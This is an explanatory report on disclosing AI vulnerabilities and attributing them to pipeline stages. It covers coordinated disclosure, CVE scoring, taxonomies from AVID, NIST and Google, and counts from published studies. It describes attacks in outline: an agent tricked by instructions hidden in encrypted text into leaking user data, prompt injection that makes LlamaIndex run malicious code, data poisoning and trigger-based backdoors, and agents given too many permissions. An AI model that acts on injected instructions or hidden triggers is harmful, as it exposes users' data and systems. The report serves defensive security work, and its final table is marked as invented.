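# Reporting AI vulnerabilities and attributing them to a stage of the development pipeline

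## What counts as an AI vulnerability, and how are vulnerabilities normally disclosed?

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that an attacker can exploit, for instance to steal data that the system can read. Reporting a vulnerability means telling the people who can fix it, usually in private at first. Attributing it means judging whether the weakness belongs to the data and training that produced the model, the file that stores it, the software that runs it, or the product and settings around it. Reporting depends on attribution, because the finder needs some idea of where the flaw lies before knowing whom to tell. Security researchers and software companies developed their reporting practices for ordinary software over several decades, and now apply them to AI with some difficulty.

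On 3 June 2026, the security firm Adversa AI told the AI developer xAI about a way to steal data through an AI agent, a program in which a language model can take actions as well as write text. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, Adversa hid instructions inside encrypted text, where the filters that screen incoming text could not read them. The agent decrypted the text and treated the result as trustworthy. An attacker could obtain the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details or timeline, and had not answered two follow-ups when Adversa published on 20 August. The technique also worked on a mode of Google's Gemini, though much less often by August.

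Someone who finds this kind of flaw could plausibly report it to three parties. The model's developer could train the model not to act on instructions that arrive this way. The maker of the agent software could block the step in which decrypted text becomes a command. Whoever runs the agent could limit the data it reaches and the outside addresses it contacts. One company may fill all three roles, but many firms license a model, build agents on it, and sell them to others to run. Adversa argued that the fix belongs in the agent software because every control that limits the attack is there, and that the model does not need fixing. If that is right, a company that sends everything labelled "AI vulnerability" to its model-safety team will send these reports to the wrong team, as *Policy Pulse* pointed out.

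### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

"Flaw" is the broadest of the four words. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form for AI, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in reply to an honest question has a flaw, even if no attacker is involved.

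A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to breach a security property. The standard properties are confidentiality (who can read something), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether it works when people need it). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public list of vulnerabilities, include these properties in their definition. Security specialists disagree about how much of a model's behaviour the term should cover.

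The term "hazard" comes from safety engineering and means a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, whether or not anyone intends harm. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words and distinguish them only by the profession that uses each.

An incident is a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Adversa's demonstration established a vulnerability, and a thief who used it on a real customer would cause an incident. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University body that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, also counts attempted violations as incidents in its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017, since revised online). A failed attack would therefore count as an incident under CERT/CC's definition but might not under the one in *FLARE-AI*.

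### The ordinary disclosure process

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it once a fix exists or an agreed period has ended. The finder discovers the vulnerability and usually reports it. The vendor made or maintains the product. Users, whom CERT/CC calls deployers, have to install the fix or protect themselves another way. Sometimes a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, passes information between the others. When a finder deals directly with a vendor, CERT/CC describes roughly the following sequence.

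1. Discovery. A researcher finds the vulnerability by deliberate testing, or an alert user notices that something looks wrong.
2. Private report. The finder works out who the vendor is and sends a description, ideally with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce the problem.
3. Validation. The vendor checks the report and acknowledges it. A joint guide from government cybersecurity agencies sets a target of two to three business days for this, according to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*.
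4. Fix. The vendor prepares a patch and tells the finder when to expect it. The finder may test the patch before release.
5. Advisory. Vendor and finder each draft a public notice, exchange drafts for comment, and arrange for an identifier. The vendor may give the patch early to other companies whose products depend on the vulnerable one.
6. Publication. Both sides publish on the agreed date, with instructions for obtaining the patch or reducing the risk. Users then have to install it.

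Validating a report is separate from prioritizing it. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), a CERT/CC proposal for a common disclosure protocol, allows a vendor to accept a report as true and still defer the work. It also allows a vendor to treat any report without a working demonstration as invalid by default. That policy saves effort with ordinary software, but it can lead a vendor to reject a report of a real flaw that appears only some of the time.

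Participants usually observe an embargo between the report and the publication date. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* defines this as an informal agreement not to publish information about the vulnerability until some future time. Once the embargo expires, nothing restricts publication. Many finders offer 90 days by convention. A longer embargo gives vendors more time to prepare but makes a leak more likely, as does telling more parties. Evidence that attackers are already using the vulnerability is normally a reason to publish sooner.

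Householder explains the purpose of the delay using six events: the vendor learns of the vulnerability, a fix is ready, users have the fix, the public learns of the vulnerability, somebody publishes an exploit (software that uses the vulnerability), and somebody observes attacks. In the best orderings, users have the fix before the public knows about the vulnerability. He calls this a rare engineering feat, since users normally have to install a fix themselves, so they have to hear about it first. Failing that, the fix should at least be ready before the public finds out, because attackers know whatever the public knows.

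Hosted AI services look better than most software on this measure. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can change it for every customer at once, and CERT/CC says the same of online software generally. Nobody can change every copy of a model at once after people have downloaded it.

If a vendor does not reply, CERT/CC advises the finder to send it a draft advisory before publishing it. CERT/CC also offers to help when a finder cannot reach a vendor, when several vendors may be affected, or when the finder and vendor disagree about whether a vulnerability exists. It avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure" because vendors use it to criticize finders who publish before a patch is available, and finders use it to criticize vendors who are slow to patch.

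### What CVE, CNA, CWE and CVSS each do

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2020-29380, is a public label for one vulnerability in a product. It lets a vendor, a company that sells scanning tools and a hospital's IT department confirm that they are discussing the same vulnerability. The identifier does not indicate severity, and it can be assigned whether or not a fix is available.

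A CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, is an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities within a stated scope. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products; others are research groups, national response teams, coordinators or companies that run bug bounties (payments for reported flaws). The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours. A vendor therefore has considerable influence over whether its product's flaws enter the CVE list, but it can't veto their inclusion. CNAs may not decide whether to assign an identifier solely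 on the type of technology, including AI, though it is still disputed whether a flaw in a model itself qualifies.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of weakness. For example, CVE-2020-29380 identifies a vulnerability in a particular product, and CWE-319 identifies its type, the transmission of sensitive information without encryption. Every CVE record must state a type or cause, and the CVE Program recommends using a CWE entry to do so. A CWE entry describes a kind of mistake that developers can look for, but it does not establish that any given product contains it.

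The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The base score reflects factors including whether an attacker can work over a network, what access the attacker needs beforehand, whether a victim has to do something, and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US National Vulnerability Database long added its own scores to CVE records. Its operator, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, no longer routinely does this when the CNA has already supplied a score, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April.

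That change gives more weight to the vendor's judgement, which can be poor. In June 2026 Citrix said that CVE-2026-8452, a memory error in its networking products, could cause unpredictable behaviour and denial of service. In August the security firm watchTowr published a working demonstration that an outsider could run code on an affected machine without logging in. *Policy Pulse* estimated that defenders who relied on Citrix's description had given the problem too low a priority for about eight weeks.

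The absence of a CVE identifier also does not show that a system is sound. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told federal agencies in August 2026 that the CVE list is not comprehensive. It gave as examples of omissions website flaws that arise from one site's unique configuration, and exploitable settings in systems that manage logins and identities. The agency still expects federal agencies to fix these problems.

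### The stages of an AI pipeline, and who controls them

Most AI systems pass through six stages, and a different organisation may control each of them.

A developer starts by gathering text, images or other examples from sources such as the open web, licensed collections and paid annotators. The developer chooses what to include, but the people who write web pages and maintain public datasets control much of the content. An attacker who can plant examples in these sources may be able to shape what a model learns, an attack researchers call data poisoning.

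Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on the data. The model's developer usually controls this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The original developer does some of it, but business customers do too, and anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. A fine-tuned model may therefore behave in ways its original developer never saw.

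The next stage is packaging and distribution, when someone saves the weights in a file and either keeps it private or uploads it to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. The publisher controls the file, and the platform controls how it is distributed. Flaws at this stage can be unrelated to what the model learned. For example, some file formats allow a file to run code on the computer that opens it.

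Serving software loads a model's weights into memory, accepts requests and returns output. Much of it is open source, and cloud providers and the large AI developers run their own versions. It has the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other server software, such as a missing login check.

At the application stage, a developer builds a product around the model by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to documents and databases, and, for an agent, giving it tools for sending email or running code. Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions, usually causes harm at this stage because the model now has access to data and tools that can be misused.

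The last stage is deployment and configuration, when a company or an individual installs the product, connects accounts, sets permissions and decides whether to expose it to the internet. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from an instance of it, such as one company's installation. An administrator can make an instance vulnerable through a careless permission setting even if the product itself is sound. Responsibility shifts back towards the vendor if that setting was the default. The CVE Program's rules say CNAs should generally treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user chose to make.

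A single flaw can therefore be correctly attributed to more than one stage. In Adversa's case, training may have left the model too ready to act on decrypted text, the agent software made that tendency exploitable, and the operator could reduce the harm by restricting the agent's access to outside addresses.

### Where AI strains the usual process

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) described the reporting of harm from AI as ad hoc, and noted that flaws in machine-learning models pose different challenges from those in traditional software. A language model's output normally involves chance, so the same input may trigger a flaw in only a certain percentage of attempts, whereas ordinary software mostly fails in the same way each time it gets the same input under the same conditions.

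A report is harder to validate when the attack succeeds only some of the time. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success. A vendor who tries the attack ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close a valid report. The vendor would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. The same uncertainty makes repairs hard to judge. When Adversa's success rate against Gemini fell, an outsider could not tell from the drop alone whether Google had fixed the weakness or had changed the model for an unrelated reason.

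An ordinary vulnerability generally comes from code someone wrote or a design decision someone made, and the vendor can change it. A model's behaviour comes from training, so its developer may have no particular line to change. The developer can instead train the model further, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit what the surrounding software lets it do. AI systems also have plenty of conventional bugs, which *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, lists alongside data poisoning and evasion (inputs built to make a model err).

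In one extreme case, CERT/CC published a notice about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them. The notice covered every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, so it was far from clear whom to notify. The inventors of gradient descent could write another paper, but that would not fix classifiers already in use. The developers who had used the method could perhaps act, but CERT/CC could not list them or even tell which products contained such a classifier. CERT/CC concluded that the usual assumption, that the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not hold for at least some AI flaws.

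Design flaws in web standards also have no single vendor and no patch, and the World Wide Web Consortium published a draft process for reporting them in August 2026.

Finally, many products may use the same model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it, and the location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. A report that gives only the name "Claude" omits much of this information.

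Shared components are familiar in ordinary software. By 2022, Householder found cases with several vendors so common that he no longer thought it useful to treat them as a separate category. The CVE Program has rules for counting these vulnerabilities. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same faulty code share one identifier. If a vulnerability comes from how a product uses another product's functions, the count depends on whether those functions can be used securely. If they can, each product that used them insecurely gets its own identifier; if not, a single identifier covers them all. It can be hard to say which of these cases applies to a language model that has to read text from strangers.

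## Which pipeline stages are AI vulnerabilities attributed to?

There is no agreed list of the stages at which an AI vulnerability can arise. Several organisations have published lists, each for its own purpose, and the same flaw can be assigned to a different stage depending on the list. Counts of vulnerabilities by stage therefore depend on which list the researchers used, and at least as much on where they looked for records.

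### AVID's effect view and lifecycle view

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US nonprofit, runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of evidence about AI failures. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes two ways to classify an entry. An auditor would use the effect view, which sorts failures into security, ethics and performance, and then into narrower categories. A developer would use the lifecycle view, which has six stages: Business Understanding (L01), Data Understanding (L02), Data Preparation (L03), Model Development (L04), Evaluation (L05) and Deployment (L06).

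AVID took the six stages from CRISP-DM, a widely used plan for data-mining projects. The plan suits a team that starts with a business question, prepares its own data, then builds and deploys a model. It works less well for a company that licenses a language model from one supplier, runs open-source software from another and builds an agent on top. Three of the six stages come before model building, while almost everything after evaluation falls under L06. That stage would have to cover both a missing login check in serving software and an agent with too many permissions.

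In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (2024), Pispa and Halunen criticized AVID more strongly, saying that it considers only model development and has no place for flaws that arise after deployment, such as a sensor feed that deteriorates over time. This is overstated, since AVID has a deployment stage (L06), but none of its six stages covers running and maintaining a system.

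Pispa and Halunen proposed three phases instead. Development includes software libraries and ready-made models that someone has tampered with. Training covers poisoned or unrepresentative data. Deployment covers use and maintenance, including a model's susceptibility to adversarial examples. Under this scheme, the same poisoned data could count as a Training flaw for the company that trained on it and as a Development flaw for another company that downloaded the resulting model.

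### NIST's training-time and deployment-time attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), that uses "stage" differently, to mean the point at which the attacker acts. In a training-time attack, the attacker interferes with the training data, labels, model parameters or training code. In a deployment-time attack, the attacker works through the inputs to a model that has already been trained. Deployment-time attacks include prompt injection, jailbreaks and attempts to extract training data.

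An attacker may act long before anyone notices the harm. Someone who poisons data to make a model useless does so during training, but users normally notice the effect only once the model is deployed. In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts at both stages, first planting training examples that contain a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and later putting the same trigger into the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

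This taxonomy deliberately excludes much of what goes wrong in AI products. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. AI also inherits the ordinary weaknesses of software, including its reliance on other people's components, but the taxonomy largely leaves those to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. It therefore assigns no stage to a missing login check, or to a failure without an attacker, such as a chatbot's inaccurate answer to an honest question.

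*Securing AI Systems* (2025) offers a simplified alternative to NIST's taxonomy, arguing that the taxonomy is complex and its categories overlap. NIST's index, for example, lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because an attacker might use it for any of those ends. But the categories overlap more in the attacker's goal than in the stage, since all four entries describe attacks at deployment time.

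### Google's three positions for each risk

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, part of its Secure AI Framework, separately marks where each of 15 risks is introduced, exposed and mitigated. A risk is "introduced" at the components through which systems, processes or people could bring it in. It is "exposed" at the components where someone can recognise or encounter it, which include more than the points where an attacker can exploit it. It is "mitigated" at the components where an organisation can reduce or remove it.

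Data poisoning can be introduced, detected and mitigated at different stages of the pipeline. An attacker could poison data before the developer collects it, while it is in storage, or during processing or training. The developer might notice during filtering, training or evaluation, or only when the finished model misbehaves. Google places mitigation early in the pipeline, through data cleaning, access control and integrity checks.

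On the same map, Google treats prompt injection differently, as inherent in AI models, because a model can confuse instructions with the data it is reading. The risk becomes visible in the model and in the software that handles its input. Mitigation includes further training and filtering inputs and outputs, so some of it happens outside the model. A separate risk, "rogue actions", arises when a developer connects a model to agents or plugins that can act, and the remedy is to grant them as few permissions as possible. The attack that Adversa reported to xAI would probably involve both risks. Adversa's view that the repair belongs in the agent software is compatible with Google's view that the underlying weakness lies in the model.

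Google's companion page, *Risks*, assigns each risk to those who train models, those who build products with them, or both, depending on who can apply the controls. Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry project, announced in September 2025 that Google had donated the framework's data and that the coalition would keep updating the map.

### One flaw under each scheme

CVE-2023-39662 is a flaw in LlamaIndex, an open-source library that connects language models to documents and data. The library had a model write Python code and then ran it. An attacker could word a request so that the model wrote malicious code, which would then run on the server of whoever had built a product with the library. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, attribute the flaw to unsafe use of the function that runs the code, without proper validation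 or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what code can do).

The closest stage in AVID's lifecycle view is Deployment, because no stage covers software built around a finished model. The attack also falls under deployment in NIST's scheme, because the attacker sends prompts to a trained model. In Pispa and Halunen's scheme, it belongs to the third phase, deployment, which includes how systems handle users' input.

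All three labels could mislead a finder deciding where to send the report. The company that deployed the product did nothing unusual, and the model's developer may never have tested it with LlamaIndex. The library's programmers made the mistake and can correct it.

Several entries on Google's map could apply. The entries for prompt injection and insecure model output both trace the risk to the model, although the remedy for insecure model output is to check what the model produces before other software uses it. The entry for insecure integrated components traces the risk to the application and its plugins and puts the remedy there too. This entry probably fits best, but someone who saw "prompt injection" in a report might well choose the entry of that name and send the report to the team that trains the model.

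AVID no longer requires records to use its own taxonomy. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced in 2026 that this taxonomy would become one of several in a shared library. A record can now carry AVID's categories, a CVSS severity score, a technique from MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) or an organisation's private labels. Majumdar's reason is that security teams, policy teams and engineers think in different categories, and no single taxonomy covers everything that could go wrong.

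The same update narrowed AVID's scope from all machine learning to general-purpose AI, which includes generative models with public weights, hosted services such as ChatGPT, developer tools, and complete applications and agents. AVID kept its older records as legacy entries and added 277 new reports. Some came from existing CVE records for AI software, and others from automated tests designed to provoke unwanted behavior in language models.

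For now, AVID will keep every new submission as a "report" and add no new "vulnerabilities" because, as Majumdar explains, people who work on AI security have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Anyone counting vulnerabilities in the newer part of AVID, by stage or otherwise, must first decide which reports qualify.

Another response is to divide the pipeline more finely. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) propose 32 stages in four layers: data, model, distribution and application. They argue that most schemes follow the engineering workflow and so combine activities that are open to different attackers. They start a new stage wherever there is a significant change in who could attack, what the attacker could reach or how the attacker would gain access.

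Batzolis and colleagues separate two kinds of training, supervised fine-tuning and what they call alignment. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example answers, and a person who selects the examples could corrupt them. In alignment, the model learns from people's preferences between answers, and the people who rank the answers could corrupt the rankings. Batzolis and colleagues also include a stage for changes made after training, such as quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. A model can appear harmless at full precision and behave differently after quantization. AVID's Model Development stage and NIST's training stage are both too broad to isolate vulnerabilities that appear only after quantization.

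Having more stages also gives people more room to disagree about where a flaw belongs. Batzolis and colleagues built their model from existing literature and describe their rule for drawing boundaries as a heuristic. It is not yet known whether two people choosing among 32 stages would usually assign the same flaw to the same stage.

Recording a flaw's location separately from the attacker's technique may help more. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) does this for 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, software for running a personal AI agent. It classifies each advisory by software layer, of which there are ten, and by attack technique, of which there are seven. "Prompt injection" then describes what the attacker does, and the layer identifies the code a maintainer should inspect. This is easier to do for one program with a known design than for an entire pipeline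 whose parts belong to different companies.

### What Wang and colleagues found in 529 vulnerabilities

Wang and colleagues measured how vulnerabilities are distributed across the software that people use to build and run language models. They searched GitHub for popular, actively maintained projects and kept 567 after removing tutorials, books and other irrelevant material. They then gathered 4,157 vulnerability records from the CVE list, GitHub's advisory database, reports by security firms and huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. They discarded duplicates, records about unrelated software and records that predated ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They read the remaining 597 by hand and found 529, in 77 projects, that were relevant and detailed enough to use.

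Two researchers independently labelled each vulnerability, using the report, any demonstration, the patch and the developers' discussion. Their labels included the affected stage, the root cause and the impact. A third researcher helped settle disagreements. On an initial tenth of the records, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two researchers then clarified their definitions and reached 0.91 on another tenth. Agreement on the full set was above 0.8.

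The counts were as follows.

| Layer | Type of project | Projects | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Data | Retrieval frameworks | 2 | 21 |
| Data | Data pipelines | 4 | 9 |
| Data | Vector databases | 3 | 8 |
| Model | Logging and operations tools | 11 | 124 |
| Model | Training frameworks | 9 | 67 |
| Model | Serving software | 9 | 21 |
| Model | Inference software | 1 | 7 |
| Model | Quantization software | 1 | 7 |
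| Application | Applications and front ends | 21 | 210 |
| Application | Agent frameworks | 12 | 41 |
| Application | Gateways to several models | 1 | 10 |
| Application | Plugins and tool calling | 3 | 4 |

Wang and colleagues attribute 7.2% of the vulnerabilities to the data layer, 42.7% to the model layer and 50.3% to the application layer. Their application-layer total of 266 is only one more than the sum of the rows, 265, which is also the number needed to reach the overall total of 529. They also draw attention to the model layer's average of 7.3 vulnerabilities per project, the highest of the three, but the application layer's average is nearly the same, at 7.2.

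Most of the flaws were familiar. Wang and colleagues classified 431 of them (81.5%) as traditional software vulnerabilities. The largest group, with 121, was path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file path to reach files that should be off limits. They classified the other 98 (18.5%) as specific to language models:

- 54 came from careless handling of resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. In 28 of these, software loaded a model file in a way that could let the file run code.
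- 24 came from trusting what a model generated, as LlamaIndex did. Prompt injection led to unwanted code, database queries or web scripts.
- 16 were failures in operations tools, mostly weak access control.
- 4 affected training that runs across several machines.

The boundary of this specific group is debatable. Wang and colleagues include the 16 failures in operations tools because of what is at stake in a language-model system, though they say these failures stem from traditional forms of attack. Without those 16, the group's share would be 15.5%. Either way, ordinary software bugs are a large majority of this collection.

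Wang and colleagues also checked running systems for 233 remotely exploitable vulnerabilities in 21 projects. They looked for installations using a search engine for internet-connected services, which returned 353,211 matches, and 63,243 of these responded when contacted. The researchers compared version information with published advisories and judged that 28,870 services, or 45.6% of those that responded, had at least one of the vulnerabilities. Three projects, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for 91.6% of the affected services. The researchers acknowledge that relying on version information can produce both false positives and false negatives.

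These services ran versions with publicly known flaws and were reachable from the internet. The programmers introduced the flaws, but the operators' decisions about updates and access kept them exploitable. The division into data, model and application layers has no deployment layer, so none of the 529 vulnerabilities could be attributed to deployment.

### The "model layer" is mostly software around models

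The "model layer" accounts for 42.7% of the AI vulnerabilities in the table, but more than half of these (124 of 226) come from logging and operations tools, which teams use to monitor models and manage prompts, rather than from what models have learned. For example, CVE-2024-5389 let a user of one such tool, Lunary, create, change or delete prompts in datasets belonging to another organisation. This is an ordinary authorization error, which retraining a model would not fix.

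Training frameworks account for another 67. These are also programs, and many of their flaws involve memory errors or poor management of computing resources. Wang and colleagues list 15 root causes for flaws specific to language models, and neither poisoned training data nor jailbreaks are among them. The closest are the 24 cases involving prompt injection, which were included because a program used the model's output unsafely.

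Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* classifies training frameworks and model code as infrastructure, while noting that others might consider them part of ordinary software development. Under Google's classification, the 67 training framework vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues placed in the model layer would count as infrastructure vulnerabilities.

The data layer's share depends even more on this kind of decision. Of its 38 vulnerabilities, 21 come from two retrieval frameworks, which fetch documents for a model to use in its answer. Yet Wang and colleagues list RAGFlow, a retrieval framework, among the application layer's tools when they describe the technology. Moving the two frameworks there would cut the data layer's share from 7.2% to 3.2% and raise the application layer's to about 54%. The remaining data-layer vulnerabilities would still be flaws in programs that process or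 store data, such as crashes in a vector database, which finds text with similar meaning.

The stage labels also depend heavily on the project. Each of the 77 projects appears in only one row of the table, so every vulnerability in a project has the same stage. Wang and colleagues assumed that a repository's name and keywords would indicate its stage, and they acknowledge that this may not always hold. For example, a flaw in the login page of a training framework would count as a training flaw. High agreement between two readers cannot rule out such errors, since both would know which project each vulnerability came from. The study is stronger evidence on root causes, which Wang and colleagues took from the reports and patches, than on stages.

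### Other counts give different totals

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, started from the whole CVE list instead of a selection of AI projects, and used a system of several AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 records (about 1.57%) were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of the whole list) were traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI depends on. The remaining third (0.52%) had implications for the attacks on AI itself that NIST's taxonomy describes. Maugeri found more of these from 2024 onwards, but still few in some of NIST's categories.

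Maugeri and Wang et al. therefore both found more ordinary software flaws than flaws specific to AI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both relied largely on the same kind of record.

A newer count by a security company is much higher. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues identified 6,086 AI-related CVE records from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 from 2025. Their yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 come to about 3.3% of all CVE records, twice Maugeri's share. Different inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap. Girnus and colleagues included graphics drivers and other software for AI hardware, which account for 3,127 of their records (51.4%).

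Their other categories include machine-learning frameworks (26.7%), tools and applications for language models (20.4%), data pipelines (12.4%) and agents (6.0%). One record can belong to several categories, so the percentages add up to well over 100 and do not give a distribution by stage. The category "AI model security" (14.4%) covers serving infrastructure, inference engines and validation systems, not models' behaviour.

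The newer figures show how quickly a distribution can become outdated. Wang and colleagues found only four vulnerabilities in plugins and tool-calling software. Girnus and colleagues counted 95 in 2025 alone in servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. Vulnerabilities in agent software rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025.

Other researchers also differ on what to count as an AI vulnerability. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* reports more than 1,250 AI-related CVE records from 50 AI vendors. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted 890 vulnerabilities in the Python packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects, including packages in Python's standard library. All 890 are relevant to somebody who runs one of those projects, but few people would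 call a bug in the standard library an AI vulnerability.

### What CVE-based counts miss

A vulnerability is included in these counts only if somebody looks for it, reports it and gets it into a public record, and each of these steps favours some pipeline stages over others.

Girnus and colleagues report that AI-related CVE records rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, and from 0.98% to 2.42% of all CVE records. Google's systematic audit of TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework, caused the spike, which Girnus and colleagues call artificial. The rise is therefore not evidence that machine-learning frameworks became less secure that year. Girnus and colleagues also conclude that the recent shift towards flaws in applications shows attackers following AI into production. This conclusion calls for the same caution, because CVE records mostly show what researchers and vendors disclosed, which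 may differ from what interests attackers.

Bug bounties can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues took 348 of their 529 vulnerabilities (66%) from the bounty platform huntr. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) took 148 of its 180 (82%) from the same platform. When several sources described one vulnerability, Hu and colleagues gave priority to huntr's version, which raises its share somewhat. Even so, the distribution in both studies partly reflects which projects attracted huntr's bounty hunters. Of the 567 projects that Wang and colleagues started with, 490 contributed no vulnerabilities. Some may be secure, and others may have received little attention.

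In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Someone who discovers that a commercial model reveals private data after an odd sequence of questions may have nowhere to report it, while open-source libraries usually have a channel for reporting conventional bugs. The developer may also change the model without publishing anything.

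A flaw in a model's learned behaviour may not qualify for a CVE identifier, which further limits what the record contains. Searching by repository name, as both Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues did, is also unlikely to find flaws that belong to no repository. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded flaws in datasets and models. Wang and colleagues point to existing research on jailbreaks, backdoors and adversarial attacks, and present their own work as covering the software around the models.

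The effect could be large. For example, if half of all AI flaws were in data or learned behaviour and half in conventional software, but a software flaw were 20 times as likely to be publicly recorded, data and learned behaviour would account for only 1 in 21 recorded flaws, or just under 5%. Nobody has measured the real ratio, so a low share of such flaws in CVE-based counts could mean that they are rare, or that they are very common but seldom recorded.

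A company that runs open-source AI software can reasonably conclude from the counts that it should update its front ends, restrict access to its operations tools and be careful about loading model files. But a developer cannot use the counts to decide whether to spend the next month cleaning training data or fixing server code.

Counting model files gives a very different result from counting software products, because one unsafe loading function may account for a single CVE record while thousands of files could exploit it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026) traced the use of 16,977 vulnerable models and found about 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 code repositories. The vulnerabilities also spread through fine-tuned versions, software packages and applications. The paper also found that developers often relied on a framework's default settings for protection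 or deliberately switched its safeguards off, and concluded that scanning the model files alone would not be enough.

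## How can anyone tell at which stage a flaw arose?

"Where is the flaw?" can mean where somebody introduced it, where an attacker can exploit it, or where somebody can repair it, and these may be different stages. For example, a poisoned web page introduces a backdoor at the data stage, and an attacker exploits it later, when people are using the finished model. The developer may then retrain the model without the page or add an input filter to catch the trigger. Google's risk map makes a similar division.

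These questions call for different evidence. Records of who changed what, and when, help show where a flaw was introduced. A working demonstration shows that an attacker can exploit one configuration. To show that a repair works, someone has to repeat the attack after the change, preferably with variations. The person who finds a flaw usually has only the demonstration, so their view of where the flaw came from is often a guess.

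### Changing one part at a time

The most direct way to improve on a guess is substitution: change one component, leave everything else alone, and repeat the attack. An investigator might make any of these comparisons:

- Keep the application and change the model. If the success rate changes, the model affects the outcome.
- Keep the model and change the application, for example by removing a tool or a permission.
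- Compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. If only the fine-tuned version is vulnerable, fine-tuning probably introduced the weakness.
- Switch a filter off and on. This shows whether the model resists the attack itself or depends on the filter.

A good comparison needs a control. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models fine-tuned on insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, while models fine-tuned on secure code did not. Without the second group, the experimenters could have blamed fine-tuning in general instead of the insecure examples.

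One example is CVE-2023-39662, a flaw in a LlamaIndex feature that answered questions about a table of data by running Python code that a model had written. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and lists version 0.7.13 and earlier as affected.

The figures below are invented. Each row represents 100 attempts at an attack of this kind.

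| Model | What the application does with the code | Model writes the attacker's code | Attacker's code takes over the server |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Runs it unchecked | 60 | 60 |
| B | Runs it unchecked | 25 | 25 |
| A before fine-tuning | Runs it unchecked | 57 | 57 |
| A | Filters it, then runs it | 60 | 2 |
| A, reworded attack | Filters it, then runs it | 52 | 41 |
| A | Runs it in an isolated container | 60 | 0 |
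| B | Runs it in an isolated container | 25 | 0 |

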